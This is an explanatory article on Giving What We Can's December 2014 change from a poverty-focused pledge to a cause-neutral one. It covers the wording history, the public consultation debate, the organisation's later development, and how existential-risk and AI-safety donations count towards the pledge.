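# Giving What We Can's 2014 change from a poverty pledge to a cause-neutral pledge

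## What the pledge said before December 2014 and which donations it allowed

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is an international society whose members publicly promise to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that can do the most good with it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, launched it in November 2009 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. GWWC said on its fifteenth anniversary that it had started with 23 members, and its history page lists 64 a year later.

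The pledge's original purpose was to fight poverty. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, a case study of the effects of Ord's research, traces the pledge's form to two of Ord's ideas. Ord held that people who judge conduct by its results should focus first on long-term commitments, because second-guessing every purchase achieves little. Ord also thought that more people would give a fixed tenth, like the old tithe, because it is less than most demanding moral theories require. Charities working on global health and development received the vast majority of members' donations in 2014, according to the University of Oxford.

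GWWC grew up inside effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in that movement prize cause neutrality, which means choosing whom to help by how much one can help them, without a prior commitment to one problem. A cause-neutral donor might end up paying for malaria nets, or for campaigns against factory farming, or for work on existential risk: the risk of human extinction, or of some permanent ruin of humanity's future, including from advanced AI. Existential risk matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. (In 2014 they mostly spoke of "far-future" causes.)

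GWWC's pledge was about poverty, but from early on some of its friends and members thought that something else mattered most. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied existential risk, was one of the organizations that gave the young society administrative help and hosted its events. Ord had been a research associate at FHI since 2006.

### Three wordings

Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Pledge History*, recovered the successive texts of the pledge from Internet Archive copies of GWWC's website, so he could date each change only to the period between two copies.

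| | Poverty wording | Developing-countries wording | Cause-neutral wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive copies | 26 July 2011 to 8 February 2014 | 3 June to 27 November 2014 | from 7 January 2015 |
| Where the member can do good | "in the developing world" | "in the developing world" | no place given |
| Purpose of the gift | "fight poverty in developing countries" | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" |
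| How long | "from today until the day I retire" | "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire" | same |
| Spirit | "without regret" | "sincerely" | same |

Under all three wordings, the member gives at least ten percent to whichever organisations can "most effectively" use it for the stated purpose. When Michelle Hutchinson opened GWWC's public consultation on the cause-neutral text in October 2014, she pointed out in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* that nearly every donor thinks their charity is effective, but a member has to believe the far stronger claim that it is the most effective one. Members therefore have to rank charities, and the three wordings differ in what they have to rank them by.

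Later edits were small. In September 2020, GWWC added blanks for the amount and the end date, and in February 2022 it added one for the start date. The sign-up text on its *Pledge to give* page no longer includes the words "now and in the years to come".

The change made in the first half of 2014 was bigger than it looks. Kaufman says it allowed donations for treatments that save lives without necessarily making anyone less poor, projects that take a long time to produce benefits, and even work on existential risk, provided the donor thinks it worthwhile when counting only the benefit to people in developing countries. Read strictly, the older poverty wording fitted badly even with the donations GWWC most wanted. Most of the money was going to health charities, but a bed net that keeps a child from dying of malaria does not obviously "fight poverty".

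Kaufman could find no discussion of this revision from the time, though he had shown a draft to GWWC and asked readers to send him any they knew of. In the October 2014 thread, a commenter writing as part of GWWC said that they had spent quite a while on the phrase about the years to come, trying to avoid philosophers' jargon. GWWC had therefore deliberated over the wording in private, and many people who followed it closely did not notice the change. The word "poverty" had been gone from the pledge for at least four months when GWWC asked the public whether to remove the reference to the developing world.

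### Did existential-risk donors already comply?

Hutchinson wrote in GWWC's consultation post of 22 October 2014 that the existing pledge already covered people who will live in the future, so the proposed change would probably make no difference to people who think the best way to help others is to make the future go well. Some readers missed this, and she wrote more bluntly in a comment later that day that a gift to an organisation trying to prevent future catastrophes would fulfil the existing pledge if the donor thought this was the most effective way to help people in the developing world. GWWC had included the phrase "now and in the years to come" to make clear that people not yet born counted too. She added that some members gave to FHI, that she believed this had been so for many years, and that it had caused no trouble.

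In a parallel example from her post, someone who thinks bioterrorism is the biggest threat to the world's poor could join GWWC and fulfil the pledge by funding work against it, even though GWWC itself would never evaluate such a charity. The pledge restricted who was to benefit, but not how the charity helped them or where it had its offices. Two of the charities GWWC most liked, one for malaria nets and one for treating parasitic worms, were based in London.

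One commenter wrote that GWWC had accepted existential-risk charities since at least 2011, and that its members included "many" donors to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk from advanced AI. A reply, apparently from GWWC's side, disputed the word "many". GWWC had 644 members, and MIRI ranked 42nd of the 43 charities on its list of recipients by the amount members had given. This suggests that the sums were tiny, though it doesn't show how many members gave to MIRI. The same reply said that GWWC let members give their pledged money anywhere, so long as this was "a sincere interpretation of the pledge".

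The phrase that Hutchinson relied on entered the pledge in February 2014 at the earliest. If members had been giving to FHI for many years, or if GWWC had accepted such gifts since 2011, then for most of that time the pledge was to fight poverty in developing countries, without the later phrase. Those members had to rely on the rule about sincerity and on their own arguments that such gifts helped the poor. One member in the thread, who disliked the practice, complained that some people had joined in the sincere belief that existential-risk or movement-building charities were the best way to help those in extreme poverty.

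Several people in the thread doubted GWWC's reading. One, who was thinking of joining because of the focus on poverty, suggested that someone worried about AI might sign on the grounds that helping the entire population of the world would help people in developing countries. This commenter found the argument intelligible but "a bit of a stretch". Another, who favoured some loosening of the pledge, agreed that the reading was plausible in some cases. But he said the best thing to do for the very long term may be quite different from the best thing to do for the next few centuries, and he doubted that effects so remote could count as helping people in "developing countries" on most precise definitions of the term. He also thought a casual listener would be very unlikely to understand the phrase that way. He would not want to have to defend his own giving on that basis, and he thought many people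 would see it as deliberate misrepresentation.

Other readers had interpreted the phrase "now and in the years to come" differently. One had always thought it meant that members should give now and keep giving in later years. Another worried that it required a student to give ten percent that year. A third pointed out that if the phrase described the length of the promise, it was redundant, since the pledge already ran until retirement. People suggested changes, such as dropping the comma before "now" or writing "present and future people in developing countries". GWWC adopted neither and kept the phrase unchanged in the cause-neutral pledge.

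Two more comments show how little known the official reading was. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the change, said he had "taken advantage of the ambiguity" in the pledge to give to causes related to existential risk, although GWWC regarded him as fully compliant. Another commenter had said on Facebook that he would not sign unless GWWC changed the text. After reading Hutchinson's explanation, he called it "an excellent revelation", took his statement back, and began to lean against the change.

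These objections matter because GWWC wanted the pledge to be a public declaration. The consultation document says that a large part of the point is for people to stand up and be counted, in public. If the pledge were mainly a promise to oneself, with GWWC keeping the register, then GWWC's reading of it and the donor's sincerity would seem to be enough. But someone who makes a public declaration also promises what a casual listener would take it to mean. The objectors were right about that, even though GWWC was entitled to say which gifts it would accept.

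### A $5,000 gift, tested three ways

Take a member who earns $50,000 and gives $5,000, the full tenth, to an AI safety charity. Has she kept her pledge?

Her donation is hard to justify under the poverty wording, which requires her to believe that her charity fights poverty in developing countries better than any other organisation does. Preventing extinction does not in itself make anyone less poor. She could argue that a catastrophe short of extinction would impoverish billions, or that well-managed AI would end poverty, and that no other use of $5,000 would do as much to reduce poverty. The pledge's text offers little support for this argument, but GWWC would have accepted it if she was sincere.

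Under the developing-countries wording, she has to rank charities by how much they help people in those countries. Extinction would kill everyone, so the natural estimate of the share of the benefit that falls there is the share of humanity living there. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer (2013), in *UN: World population to reach 8.1 billion in 2025*, reported United Nations figures showing that 5.9 billion of the world's 7.2 billion people, or 82%, lived in developing regions. The UN projected 8.2 billion out of 9.6 billion, or 85%, for 2050. Counting only people in developing countries therefore removes less than a fifth of the benefit of preventing extinction, and by the UN's projection the part removed shrinks over time.

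A commenter in the thread, using estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the cost of saving a life at roughly ten times an earlier figure of $500, so $5,000 given to a good health charity saves about one life. Suppose, purely for illustration, that our member believes her $5,000 gift lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Counting only people alive in 2013, that is worth 7.2 lives in expectation worldwide, 5.9 of them in developing countries. Both figures are greater than one, so her gift qualifies under the developing-countries wording as well as the cause-neutral one. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change, but the pledge depended on what she sincerely believed.

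More generally, if a share *s* of the benefit goes to people in developing countries, an existential-risk charity has to be more than 1/*s* times as good as the best poverty charity to be the better choice under the developing-countries wording. With *s* at 82%, that is 1.22 times. The restriction therefore affects only donors who think the existential-risk charity is better, but by less than 22%. There are probably almost no such donors. One commenter said it was understandable to think FHI much better or much worse than a charity that treats parasitic worms, but that they knew of nobody who thought the two equal.

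The result depends on what "developing" means, which the pledge never defined. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2013) applies the term to every country in Africa, in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in Asia except Japan, along with most of the Pacific islands. That includes Singapore, Qatar and South Korea, which few donors have in mind when they think of the global poor. The UN's list of 49 least developed countries is much narrower. Those countries had around 900 million people in 2013, according to UNFPA, the UN's population agency. On that definition, the share falls to about an eighth, and the member in the example gets 0.9 expected lives for her $5,000 and narrowly fails. She would pass if she thought her gift slightly more effective, or if she counted the next generation.

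A harder case is a donor whose whole argument rests on the distant future. Suppose she thinks her $5,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Counting only people alive today, that is worth less than a hundredth of a life, far less than bed nets would achieve. She still gives to AI safety because she counts the enormous number of people who might live over the next many thousands of years. It is hard to say what "people in developing countries" could mean at that distance, and here the objector in the thread seems to have had the stronger argument. GWWC accepted such gifts, but they fit the old wording only on a generous reading. The cause-neutral wording covers them, since people in the far future are plainly "others".

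If the same member gave her $5,000 to a group that campaigns against factory farming, the direct benefit would go to animals and none of it to people in developing countries, even if the farms were in Kenya. The donation would therefore not meet the earlier pledge, however effective she thought the campaign was, unless its side effects on human health alone did more good than the bed nets. Under the cause-neutral wording, she would comply if she believed that this was the best use of the money, because Hutchinson stated that GWWC understood improving the lives of others to include the welfare of animals.

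In December 2014 the rule changed for donors who put animals first. It also changed, at least on paper, for anyone who sincerely thought the best opportunity was to help people in a rich country, although GWWC expected that to be rare. Most donors to AI safety had already been allowed to give as they did, but had needed an argument about the world's poor to explain why. After the change, they could state their actual reason. Hutchinson made a similar point during the consultation, saying the shift would matter more to people focused on animal welfare than to those concerned about future risks to humans.

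## How the change was proposed, opposed and decided

GWWC consulted its members before proposing the change publicly. Staff sent them a document with the new text, the reasons for it and a list of the staff's own concerns, and Hutchinson asked for comments in the members' Facebook group and by mailing list. By the summer of 2014, one outside commenter had emailed her about the wording. Only a few months earlier, GWWC had changed the pledge's aim in developing countries from fighting poverty to helping people. A long delay followed because Hutchinson was on sabbatical to finish her PhD. On 22 October she posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, with the members' document underneath.

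The delay made some members suspicious. One, posting as Arrowind, remembered that many people in the Facebook group had been unhappy and had called the change a big loss. Arrowind was disappointed to see an "apparent determination to push this through regardless of our wishes". Hutchinson apologised for the delay and replied that GWWC was still gathering information. Both had a point, since her post asked real questions, including whether non-members would join, but also said that the staff and trustees were all inclined to make the change.

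### The case for one pledge

Hutchinson's main argument was about timing. MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer each had a book on effective altruism due in the coming year, which might bring a great many people into the movement. Hutchinson worried that the term would get watered down until people could call themselves effective altruists without doing anything differently. She wanted the movement to have one clear action as its minimum standard, and giving 10% to the most effective charities was the obvious candidate. She also thought that a large, united group would persuade others better than scattered groups.

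A minimum standard is of little use if many committed people can't sign it. Before the change, donors who put animals first had no place in GWWC. Hutchinson thought that separate organisations for separate causes gave newcomers the impression that they had to pick one cause and exclude the rest, which she called "antithetical to effective altruism".

Another argument for the change was that the pledge lasts so long. A student who signs at twenty is committing for forty years or more. If she later decides that ending factory farming would do more good than fighting poverty, the old pledge would push her out of GWWC, even though she still gives a tenth of her income to the best charity she can find. One commenter argued that nobody open to changing causes should make such a promise early in life, even if they currently think poverty is the best cause. Another gave to poverty charities and did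 not expect to stop, but was still uncomfortable with the pledge because they changed their mind about a lot of things. This was probably the best argument for the change, because it meant the restriction could put off even people who planned to keep giving to poverty charities.

Scott Alexander made a practical version of the same point. He called the pledge "social technology" that keeps people honest about giving, and said that if GWWC kept it only for poverty, he would encourage other causes to copy it. But then anyone who changed their mind about which cause to support would have to leave one pledge and take another, and he thought everybody would end up wishing there were only one.

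GWWC proposed to change very little else. It would keep its mission and branding and continue to evaluate only global poverty charities, a category in which it already included climate change. A new page, perhaps titled "Beyond poverty", would direct people interested in animals to Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities.

### The alternatives GWWC rejected

Another organisation could have run the cause-neutral pledge. GWWC had discussed this with Effective Altruism Outreach, which promoted the movement, but Hutchinson said the group was not interested. She also thought it would take a great deal of work to copy GWWC's donation-tracking pages, member database, newsletters, and community with several years' credibility.

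One critic replied that most of this was computer code, which GWWC could share. The critic also argued that GWWC had earned its credibility as an anti-poverty organisation, so the credibility would be a handicap in promoting anything broader. The critic thought a neutral outsider who spent ten minutes on the website would be very surprised to hear that GWWC was "also anti-robot, and anti-bacon". Hutchinson was happy to share the code, but said that having a staff member talk to people individually before they joined had made a big difference. The critic suggested that another organisation could hire such a person, or share GWWC's. The critic seems to have been right about the practical side. But another organisation couldn't easily copy GWWC's community of several hundred people who had made the promise and kept it, though they had promised something narrower.

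GWWC could also have offered two pledges side by side. Hutchinson thought people would confuse two such similar texts. Hiding the cause-neutral one deep in the website would reduce the confusion but would also defeat the purpose of a public declaration. She could draw on GWWC's earlier "Give More Tomorrow" pledge, which was for people who wanted to commit to giving once they got a pay rise or a first job. Psychological research suggested that promises about the future work well, but hardly anyone took to the pledge and it mostly caused confusion. This is fairly weak evidence, because Give More Tomorrow differed from the main pledge in when people would start giving, not in whom they would help. A donor who cares about animals would have had a much clearer reason to choose one pledge over the other.

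One commenter drafted a version of the two-pledge plan in which GWWC would keep its poverty pledge and the whole movement would share a broader one that no single organisation had to own. Under the draft, members would give to "the worthiest causes" and "the most credible interventions", so that the Church of Scientology, for example, could not qualify just by being sincere. Hutchinson found the suggestions useful but repeated that GWWC was very hesitant to have two pledges.

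The last alternative already existed as the EA Donation Registry, a website where people could publish any giving plan, for any cause and any amount. Tom Ash and others had built it, told GWWC about it in April 2014 and put it online in May, partly for donors whose causes the GWWC pledge left out. Hutchinson thought that committed effective altruists would use the registry to share information, whereas the pledge gave everyone the same promise and a community to join. Ash largely agreed, and saw the two as complementary. He added that people who had never heard of effective altruism were more likely to respond to well-evidenced poverty charities, which he saw as a reason for GWWC to keep its message about poverty clear. Another commenter thought the registry was enough, and that if people wanted a fixed 10% promise, a simple online form would provide most of what they needed.

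### Would the other causes use up poverty's good name?

Gregory Lewis wrote the fullest case against the change. He noted that basically all morally serious people approve of giving generously to the very poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have much less support from common sense. With a poverty pledge, GWWC could therefore teach ordinary people to look carefully at evidence without first asking them to believe anything strange. He also thought that people who joined because of poverty, and never accepted the effective altruism movement's other beliefs, helped stop it from becoming an insular and overconfident monoculture. Those people might stay away if GWWC became an openly effective altruist organisation.

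Lewis agreed that the movement needed a serious cause-neutral commitment, but he did not believe GWWC could provide it and stay focused on poverty. Its website never mentioned animal suffering, and its tagline included the words "join us in the fight against global poverty". He feared that the mission would be "incrementally hollowed out", or that insiders who no longer believed in it would maintain it as a facade. He preferred a parallel organisation or no central organisation.

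Hutchinson accepted that GWWC's credibility came from its focus on poverty. She replied that GWWC was trying to convince people that effectiveness matters, that fighting poverty is amazingly effective, and that people in rich countries are lucky and should commit to giving. She did not see how admitting that something else might be even more effective weakened this message. She also pointed out that some members already gave to FHI or to the climate charity Cool Earth, and that this had not distracted GWWC from poverty. But such members were a small minority in 2014, so this was weak evidence of what would happen if they became a large one.

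A member called AlasdairGives objected more bluntly, saying he had joined because GWWC was committed to one cause and was "not a club for EA types in general". He thought the change would let causes with "philosophical and/or practical baggage" trade on the reputation of charities that fight malaria, while doing nothing for the poor. One supporter of the change answered that the causes were not really competitors, since nearly everyone involved wanted to save lives and disagreed only about how. Another commenter pointed out that they do compete for time and money. AlasdairGives said he had not joined to save lives wherever and whenever they occur. He wanted to help people alive today in ways he could demonstrate, and said he would probably leave if the pledge changed.

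AlasdairGives described himself as fairly open about causes, as long as they had provable impact. But another commenter pointed out that someone who follows the evidence can't know that it will always favour poverty charities, and so has no good reason to promise to support them for life.

AlasdairGives also predicted that GWWC's research would drift to other causes, because it would have little reason to study only one if many members gave to others. Hutchinson expected no such pressure, because almost everyone interested in effective altruism agrees that the world at large badly underrates helping people in developing countries, even if they don't think it is the best cause. AlasdairGives had the better argument about incentives, but only GWWC's later conduct could show whose prediction was right.

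### Was poverty a way in to something else?

Some of the sharpest exchanges were about motives. One commenter wrote that much of the management of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed GWWC, thought existential risk, animals or other speculative causes were more important than poverty. A second replied that this felt odd, given that the managers were recruiting people who cared about poverty. A third said people focused on existential risk or on building the movement commonly believed that poverty was a good introduction and that recruits would later switch to other causes. A fourth called it "disingenuous" not to acknowledge this.

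The reply was that people who believe this usually do say so. Effectiveness is hard to grasp, and familiar examples help. GWWC itself often began its talks by comparing ways to tackle HIV, and nobody concluded that it cared only about HIV. It used this example because the contrast between treating a cancer associated with AIDS and distributing condoms shows how much cost-effectiveness can vary.

This is a good defence of using poverty as an example, but a weaker one of asking people to make a lifelong promise about poverty while hoping they will change their minds. The cause-neutral wording partly solves that problem, since a new member promises only to support whatever she thinks best. But it also means members can switch causes without breaking a promise, which is what the critics feared.

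People also disagreed about how the movement treated members who stayed focused on poverty. One commenter said that other effective altruist organisations often seemed to regard them as "incomplete or fledgling EAs", and another had noticed the same attitude, especially in Oxford. Hutchinson had seen some of it online but not in person, "at least in Oxford". She expected it to pass because both forthcoming books were largely about poverty. She also denied that GWWC wanted the change because its staff had lost faith in poverty as a cause. Some people at GWWC did think other causes were more effective, but she said this was no more common than when GWWC began.

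### Would the new text let in anything?

AlasdairGives asked whether GWWC would welcome people who give 10% of their income to spread evangelical churches, or donors to Hindu cow sanctuaries, since they too might sincerely believe that they had found the best way to help others. A supporter replied that people can hold equally bizarre beliefs about how to help the poor, so the old text hardly kept out people with such beliefs. Another commenter accepted this in theory but said that members did not hold such beliefs in practice, and that nothing in the new text would exclude the many people who tithe to their churches. The commenter thought a mass influx was unlikely unless somebody organised it.

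GWWC itself worried that new members would think a local charity was good enough. It relied on its website, its recommended charities, and conversations with people before and after they joined to make clear that this was usually wrong. It also considered adding a line to the pledge about the evidence that some organisations are "orders of magnitude more effective than others".

One commenter thought the problem went deeper, because someone who distrusts reports about distant projects might sincerely conclude that a local charity is the best choice, and would then satisfy the pledge. Another answered that the pledge requires members to be minimally reasonable as well as sincere. On this view, if the evidence shows that a distant charity's reports are accurate, a member has to take that into account. This seems the natural reading of a promise about what is *most* effective, but GWWC had no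 procedure for judging whether a member had been reasonable enough. The old wording had the same gap, but it mattered less because that wording specified whom members had to help.

### Would it raise any new money?

Several non-members said they would sign the new pledge, and many of them seemed to be giving already. One commenter concluded that admitting them would raise little extra money and might put off newcomers for whom joining would be a real change in behaviour. The commenter also feared that a vaguer pledge would be easier to take lightly, having just seen a member say on Facebook that he did not keep the pledge and saw no problem with that.

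The answer was that a pledge is a commitment device, something people do now to make it harder to back out later. A donor who gives to existential-risk charities today may be more likely to be giving in ten years' time if she has promised to. The size of this benefit depends on how often donors stop. Suppose someone with a forty-year career ahead of her gives $5,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. She will give for just under 10 years on average. If the pledge cuts the yearly chance to 5%, the average rises to about 17 years, adding around $38,000 in donations, even though she gives no more in the year she signs. Nobody in the thread had figures for how often donors stop, with or without a pledge, so the size of the benefit was unknown.

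Hutchinson conceded most of the objection, agreeing that people who would not change their behaviour would probably bring little direct benefit by joining. She said her main reason was still to make the pledge the standard step for newcomers, which required most people already in the movement to be members. She gave more weight to the worry about seriousness, and said that GWWC was contacting members to ask whether they were keeping their promise.

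Another commenter said that once people understand that some charities do far more good than others, they rarely forget it ("It's a hard idea to unsee!"), but they may well find it harder to keep giving as much. If so, people need a pledge mainly to keep giving ten percent, and naming a cause in it adds little, which supports the case for change. The commenter still thought that mentioning poverty helped with outreach because it made GWWC more credible.

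### What the consultation could show

A non-member posting as alw, in *All of alw's Comments + Replies*, wanted the change. Their interest in effective altruism came mainly from concern about ecosystems and the climate, and they would not sign a pledge that excluded donations to those causes. Another person said they would strongly consider joining, but was "really uncomfortable with the prospect of environmentalists joining GWWC". A couple who were starting a local effective altruism group decided against making it a GWWC chapter when they learned that GWWC was not cause-neutral. On the other side, one non-member had been seriously considering the pledge but probably wouldn't take it if the text changed, since much of the appeal was a community focused on global poverty. A few people would not sign either version because they did not want to commit to donating at all.

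Hutchinson reported that responses from existing members were "around evenly split" for and against the change. This was better than she had expected, and some members were strongly in favour. She did not say how many replied, which makes the split hard to interpret. If, for example, 60 of GWWC's 644 members had answered, 30 on each side, support among all members could have been anywhere from 5% to 95%.

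People in the thread disagreed about the direction of the bias. Jess Whittlestone, who supported the change, thought opponents would be more likely to speak up, so an even split would mean that most members were in favour. One opponent had felt awkward objecting and found it "much easier to say 'Great!'". Others pointed out that a poll of members leaves out everyone who disliked the old pledge too much to sign it. Forum votes don't settle the matter either. Lewis's comment scored 25 and the one about new money scored 23, against 22 for Hutchinson's own post, but readers often vote for a comment because it is well argued, and non-members could vote too.

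The consultation did not include the people the critics worried about most, members of the public who had not yet heard of GWWC and might find a promise about poverty more attractive than one about "others". Hutchinson said she would be somewhat surprised if people who agreed with GWWC's recommendations refused to sign because the pledge was too broad. She planned to test this on people who knew little about GWWC, and a group of student consultants was going to help collect data on the wording. The consultation showed that the old text was keeping some committed donors out and that the new one would lose GWWC some people's goodwill, but it could not show which group was larger.

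### Adoption in December

GWWC adopted Hutchinson's proposed wording unchanged in early December, about six weeks after the public post. It left out its own line about orders of magnitude and made none of the edits that commenters had suggested, such as writing "10%" in figures, putting "most" in italics, or keeping the opening reference to the developing world. Hutchinson had already explained that this reference might look duplicitous in a cause-neutral pledge. She also said that members' responses had strengthened GWWC's resolve to keep its mission and branding, though the document they were responding to already included that promise.

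There seems to have been no formal announcement. No post title mentions the pledge in Giving What We Can's blog listings for 24 October to 18 November 2014, when the forum debate was recent, or for 27 November to 23 December. Hutchinson had planned to write up the points people had raised and GWWC's revised thinking, but none of these titles suggests that she published it there. In its review of the year, Giving What We Can mentioned the decision in one sentence, saying that "after lots of discussion and input" it had amended the wording that new members would take from then on. Two members, Ravi Patel and Luke Llott, then led a recruitment event in response to the change.

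GWWC did not change the promises existing members had already made. During the consultation, Hutchinson had said they could choose whether to move to the new pledge. The review's reference to new members is consistent with this, although it doesn't mention the choice. A member who had promised to help people in developing countries was therefore still bound by that promise. But she now belonged to a society whose newer members had promised something broader, which was the main loss for people like AlasdairGives, who had joined as much for the other members as for the promise.

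## What GWWC did after the change and what counts towards the pledge now

At first GWWC mostly did what it had promised. Its website and talks were still about global poverty, and the charities it recommended all worked in global health. But Hutchinson now described the organisation as "fundamentally cause neutral", so she admitted that its choice of material might look surprising.

She argued in defence that cause neutrality is about how people choose causes, and doesn't settle whose welfare counts. She imagined giving to a campaign for gay marriage in Church of England churches because her family had always married in the same parish church and her younger sibling could not. That would not be cause neutral, because she would be choosing the cause based on a personal connection. A donor who compares causes impartially and chooses malaria nets is cause neutral, even if she gives no weight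 to animals or to people not yet born. One commenter concluded that GWWC could reasonably recommend what is best on most people's values, and leave the more controversial values to other organisations.

This makes a neutral pledge consistent with a website about poverty, but it fits less well with GWWC's promise to keep its mission. Hutchinson now said GWWC's aim was to make it normal for people in rich countries to give a tenth of their income to the organisations they think are most effective, which doesn't mention poverty.

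### The merger and the first AI safety recommendation

The bigger change came in July 2016, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged four of its largely separate project teams, including GWWC's, under MacAskill as chief executive. Hutchinson left to help set up a research institute in Oxford. GWWC kept its name, pledge and website but no longer had its own team. *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2016) listed CEA's aims for the next few years, including a greater focus on cause neutrality "rather than a focus on global poverty". CEA would also encourage new local groups to call themselves effective altruism groups instead of GWWC groups.

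The merger also ended GWWC's own list of recommended charities. That list overlapped with GiveWell's and relied heavily on GiveWell's research, so CEA decided to recommend GiveWell's top charities instead. GWWC's researchers turned to advising major donors. In 2014 the critics had feared that GWWC's research would drift to other causes, but GWWC first stopped doing its own research and still sent donors to poverty charities.

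On 22 March 2017 GWWC began recommending Effective Altruism Funds, a CEA service that pools donations and lets specialists decide where they go. One of its four funds was the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, including AI safety. This seems to be the first time GWWC recommended a fund that supports AI safety, more than two years after it changed the pledge. Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) says GWWC did this because some members wanted to fulfil their pledge in areas other than global development and animal welfare, and no evaluator was helping donors find top charities in those areas.

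A month later GWWC announced that it was merging its donation trust into CEA. Since 2013 the trust had received £4.5 million from 3,500 donors, but under its legal purposes it could fund only work on global poverty. Giving What We Can (2017) explained that many members also gave to other causes, and CEA's purposes were broad enough to cover those donations.

GWWC did little for the next three years. Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes* (2021) lists as a mistake how little staff time CEA gave the project after the merger. Julia Wise, the main person responsible for it from 2017, already had a full-time job looking after the community's welfare. The pledge's sign-up form also didn't work for two weeks in 2017. CEA hired Luke Freeman in 2020 to run GWWC, which was operating independently again by July 2021.

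The relaunched GWWC says it is working towards a world without preventable suffering or existential risk, and it has not gone back to being a poverty organisation. The promise about branding, at least, has lapsed completely. The website menu lists existential risk beside global health and animal welfare, and Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, a 2026 campaign page made with the video channel Rational Animations, opens with the words "Unsafe AI".

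### Did the new wording cause this?

GWWC's later changes mostly did not result from the new pledge, or at least not directly. MacAskill's reasons for the merger would have applied equally under the old one. He said that as the term "effective altruism" caught on, people had come to treat CEA as a single organisation. Its teams were duplicating each other's work with local groups, joint decisions were slow, and he had more free time after the publicity for his book died down. GWWC stopped publishing its charity list because it was too similar to GiveWell's. The Long-Term Future Fund came from CEA, and its manager came from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder.

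GWWC could also have recommended that fund under the old wording, since it had accepted gifts to existential-risk charities then. But it needed the new wording to recommend the Animal Welfare Fund, which it added on the same day.

The wording had a slower effect through the membership. When GWWC resumed its research, it chose which evaluators to examine partly based on which funds its donors already supported. AlasdairGives had predicted a very similar incentive in 2014. Nobody knows how many of those donors would have joined under the old wording.

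The pledge is also hard to separate completely from the movement, because some of the same people were behind both. MacAskill co-founded GWWC and led the merger. If GWWC had kept the developing-countries wording, CEA would probably still have promoted AI safety to its donors under another name.

### What GWWC recommends in 2026

Since 2023, GWWC has evaluated evaluators, meaning organisations that assess charities or make grants with other people's money. It doesn't evaluate charities itself. GWWC admits that it previously chose evaluators based on factors such as their reputation in the movement. For each evaluation, its researchers now identify the questions most likely to change their decision, show those questions to the evaluator for comment, and investigate until they think they can justify a conclusion.

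In the first round, GWWC's researchers looked into six organisations but decided not to complete one of the investigations. They spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each, including planning and correspondence. They had little specialist knowledge of the fields involved and didn't always get all the relevant information.

Two of the six made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They were the Long-Term Future Fund and the philanthropic adviser Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option in the area and found no clear reason to prefer one fund to the other, so it recommended both and created its own Risks and Resilience Fund to split donations equally between them.

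GWWC had a conflict of interest, because it and Effective Altruism Funds were then both projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures. In the discussion under *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (Hoeijmakers, Townsend and colleagues, 2023), Hoeijmakers acknowledged the conflict and pointed to the criticisms in GWWC's published reports. He also noted that GWWC had not recommended two other funds from the same group, though this was because it hadn't yet looked into them.

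Both recommended funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that GWWC approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. Gifts that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds for their last grants. Some later gifts may go to the nuclear fund, but GWWC expects to hold at least part of that money until it has evaluated more grantmakers in early 2027.

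As of December 2026, Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* lists six options in global health, two in animal welfare, and one for catastrophic risks, which is GWWC's own fund. Donors can also use GWWC's website to give to the Transformative AI Fund, which Effective Altruism Funds launched in August as a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. GWWC does not recommend it yet, because it has new managers and a narrower remit. In its profile, *Transformative AI Fund*, GWWC counts it as a good sign that the old fund's managers handed on roughly $1 million they could have distributed themselves. The campaign page about unsafe AI therefore leads to a fund that has no vetted AI safety grantmaker for new gifts.

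GWWC also declines to say which of its three areas is best. In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* (Adams, 2024), a donor named Vasco Grilo argued that this is not cause neutrality. He estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages are 462 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and thought an organisation that judges by impact should say so. Adams, GWWC's head of marketing, replied that the ranking depends heavily on the donor's values. Another member added that the pledge should be tied to the method of choosing, because the answer changes with the assumptions. Grilo is right that GWWC's neutrality now differs from Hutchinson's. She was describing donors who compare causes and pick one, whereas GWWC now vets options within three causes and leaves the comparison between causes to the donor.

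### How a member decides whether a gift counts

Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* lets members give wherever they sincerely believe their money will most effectively improve the lives of others, whether or not GWWC recommends the recipient. In 2017, after repeated questions about the pledge, GWWC clarified that the recipient need not be a registered charity and could be an advocacy or lobbying group. It now also counts gifts to individuals, for instance to support a research project. But a gift made for another reason, such as a personal connection, should come on top of the pledged amount.

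The member in the earlier example earns $50,000 and owes $5,000. Her donation counts if she gives it to the Transformative AI Fund because she thinks nothing else would do more good, even though GWWC hasn't evaluated the fund. It doesn't count if she thinks bed nets would do more good but gives to the fund because her brother works there.

Read literally, the pledge lets her give half to the fund and half to bed nets only if she thinks they are equally good or can't tell which is better. GWWC is more relaxed. Its *Donation platform* has an "All Causes Bundle", and Adams noted without disapproval that some donors prefer to spread their giving. In practice, "most effectively" seems to mean something like "among the best options I know of".

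A gift to a group that lobbies for AI regulation counts on the same terms. GWWC gives lobbying for nuclear weapons safety as an example of how an organisation can do good indirectly. Gifts to lobbying groups often don't qualify for a tax deduction, and the 2017 clarification let members who expect little or no deduction calculate their 10% from after-tax income. On that basis, our member would owe $4,000 if she pays $10,000 in tax.

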